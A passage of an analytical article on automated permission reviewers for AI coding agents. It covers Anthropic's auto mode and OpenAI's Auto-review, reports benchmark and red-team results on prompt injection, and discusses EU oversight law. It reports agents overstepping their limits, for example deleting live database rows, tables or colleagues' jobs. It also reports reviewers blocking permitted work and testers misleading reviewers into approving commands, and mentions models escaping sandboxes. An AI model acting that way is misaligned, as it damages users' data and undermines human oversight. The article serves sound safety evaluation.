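In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of attempts, caused by prompt injection, to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their own testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that it cannot detect harm an agent does inside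 the sandbox.

Auto-review has changed less than auto mode since October. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which runs to 18 November, lists only small adjustments to the reviewer. On 5 November, OpenAI documented rules that force fresh human approval for chosen commands. The company still appears more cautious about the feature than Anthropic. In September, OpenAI advised users to start with ordinary approval requests for most tasks, and users had to turn on Auto-review in the desktop app's settings.

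### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety software had flagged all of them for review, and they came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Anthropic reports serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. The rate was higher in the manually approved sessions at every level of severity it tested.

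These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they are hard to interpret. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each group contain serious harm, all of which the software flags. The two modes would be equally dangerous. But if the software flags 95 manual sessions in total and 250 auto-mode sessions, because auto-mode sessions run longer and contain more that looks odd, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. These counts are invented, as Anthropic gives neither the number of flagged sessions nor the total in each mode.

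Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. People working on live systems may have kept manual approval because mistakes there do more harm, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Auto mode could also look worse than it is, because a long unattended session gives an agent more chances to do damage.

A person may also not have seen a harmful action that was counted as "manually approved", because many users have saved rules that let some shell commands run unseen. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so part of the gap may reflect that suspension rather than the reviewer's judgement. The comparison is still evidence that auto mode did not lead to an obvious surge in damage, but it does not show that switching modes halves the risk.

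### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

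Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That includes the attacks Anthropic had worked on, so the result for new ones may be slightly worse. If the reviewer had also started by missing 12% of the unseen attacks, its new miss rate would be

0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 7.8%

This is still an improvement. Anthropic stresses that the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, so 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

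Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

The zero for auto mode is weak evidence about its reviewer, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models with no permission checks, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. For Codex, the attack success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review. The trial is therefore better evidence that OpenAI's reviewer helps than that Anthropic's does, although Claude Code was clearly the safer product in this test.

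The result of zero successes also does not rule out other kinds of attack. If the ten runs of each scenario count as one result, zero successes in 72 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4% in similar scenarios. The scenarios were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adapt. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that on 26 August, less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. The attack succeeded in 60% to 80% of a handful of runs, too few to estimate a rate but enough to show that the risk was not zero.

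### When the user leaves the limits unstated

In everyday work, vague requests are the harder problem for a reviewer. In Anthropic's own test in March, auto mode missed about nine of 52 real cases of overreach (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to it.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark built around such requests. Its 128 prompts ask an agent to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files or project branches. Many of the prompts are vague about which ones. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel the "stale jobs" in a range of tickets when some of those jobs belong to colleagues.

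The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the benchmark allowed, and 115 of those ran anyway (81.0%). Of the 115, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode lets through without review. Among the actions the reviewer judged, it let through 70.3% of those the benchmark prohibited and blocked 31.9% of those it allowed.

Ji and colleagues say that their 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's examples of overreach came from ordinary work, whereas AmPermBench is designed to put permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

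In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks on newer products. The reviewer missed 54% of the forbidden actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules the reviewers had not been told, since those rules appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read.

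The researchers then added a statement of the limits to each request, for example that the agent may delete only test files that belong to the user and to one project. They gave the reviewers the same recorded actions again:

| Reviewer | Forbidden actions allowed, before | After | Permitted actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
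| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stronger models did not improve results as much. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 attempts. Stating the limits clearly therefore helped more than using a better reviewer, at least for agents that had not been hijacked.

Some errors remained even with clear limits. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. It let those 16 run because the damage looked small, even though it had classified them as actions the user had not permitted.

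Yang and colleagues took the added limits from the benchmark's answer key, so the limits were always complete and correct. Real users will forget some. In Yan's study, people who wrote standing rules blocked less overreach than people who judged each action. But the user knows whose files may be deleted, and a reviewer can't work that out from a request that doesn't mention it. When the limits are missing, the reviewer should ask the user for them.

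### Who should have the last word

The best argument for replacing human approvers is that an automated reviewer doesn't get tired, while many users avoid approval requests altogether. Anthropic says that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about some shell commands. For actions these users no longer review, even a reviewer that misses 17% of overreach adds a check. Anthropic credits its reviewer with stopping an agent from killing processes across roughly two thousand parts of a computing cluster, using a command that a busy person might well have approved.

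Vendors also benefit from fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that auto-mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more code changes. This commercial interest is a reason to want more safety evidence from people who don't sell agents, though it doesn't make the existing evidence wrong.

Willison accepts the fatigue argument but is more concerned about the harmful actions that auto mode still allows, especially when an attacker is involved. For example, an agent might install a malicious software package as an apparently routine part of its work. He doubts that any version of auto mode could protect against this.

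Even a low miss rate gives a persistent attacker a fair chance. At 7% per attempt, and if attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is

1 − 0.93³ = 20%

Willison's answer is to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

Sandboxes and fixed limits are useful because they apply the same rule every time, unlike a model. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Software with no network connection can't send a file over the network, however persuasive the explanation for sending it. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which Anthropic published when it launched the feature, also recommended isolated environments.

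Fixed limits also have drawbacks. Somebody has to set them up for each new tool, and a sandbox can't contain a bank transfer. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites research in which leading models reliably broke out of badly configured sandboxes and managed about 40% of some harder escapes. The newsletter recommends using fixed limits and a reviewer together, which seems right, because the reviewer can judge actions that the limits have to permit.

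Others would keep a human approver for irreversible actions. A person can know that a database that seems abandoned holds the only copy of last year's accounts, and can be held accountable for deleting it. If such requests are rare, fatigue matters less. Anthropic gives similar advice for high-stakes changes to live systems, and users can enforce it with "ask" rules. These rules match the wording of a command, so Anthropic recommends a checking script for anyone who needs a firmer guarantee.

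This approach works only if the software recognises an irreversible action before it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that users had requested and auto mode allowed. One deployed a program but also overwrote its source code, and the other updated a database but also deleted three tables. A reviewer that received a report of each command's effects from a trial run blocked both, and the agent then completed the tasks safely. A human approver would need that report just as much. Across the wider test, such reports added about 0.2 cents per task.

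### What EU law requires

For some systems, the law settles part of the dispute. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
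- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 14 requires oversight measures proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and setting. It does not require a person to approve every action. An automated reviewer could therefore block or sort actions in a high-risk system, but it could not be the only oversight, because the article requires "natural persons" to oversee the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

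High-risk systems include many that affect people's access to jobs, education, credit or public benefits, and some used in policing, border control, the courts and critical infrastructure. AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, can also qualify. Normally, an agent that ranks job applicants, as in one of the HAT-Lab tasks, would be high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent or the clerk's payment assistant would not.

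Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but EU amendments that year postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The article sets no minimum catch rate, and Skitka's results suggest that making people aware of automation bias only partly protects them from it. An employer who has one recruiter confirm hundreds of AI rankings a day would have a person in the loop but would struggle to show that the oversight was effective.
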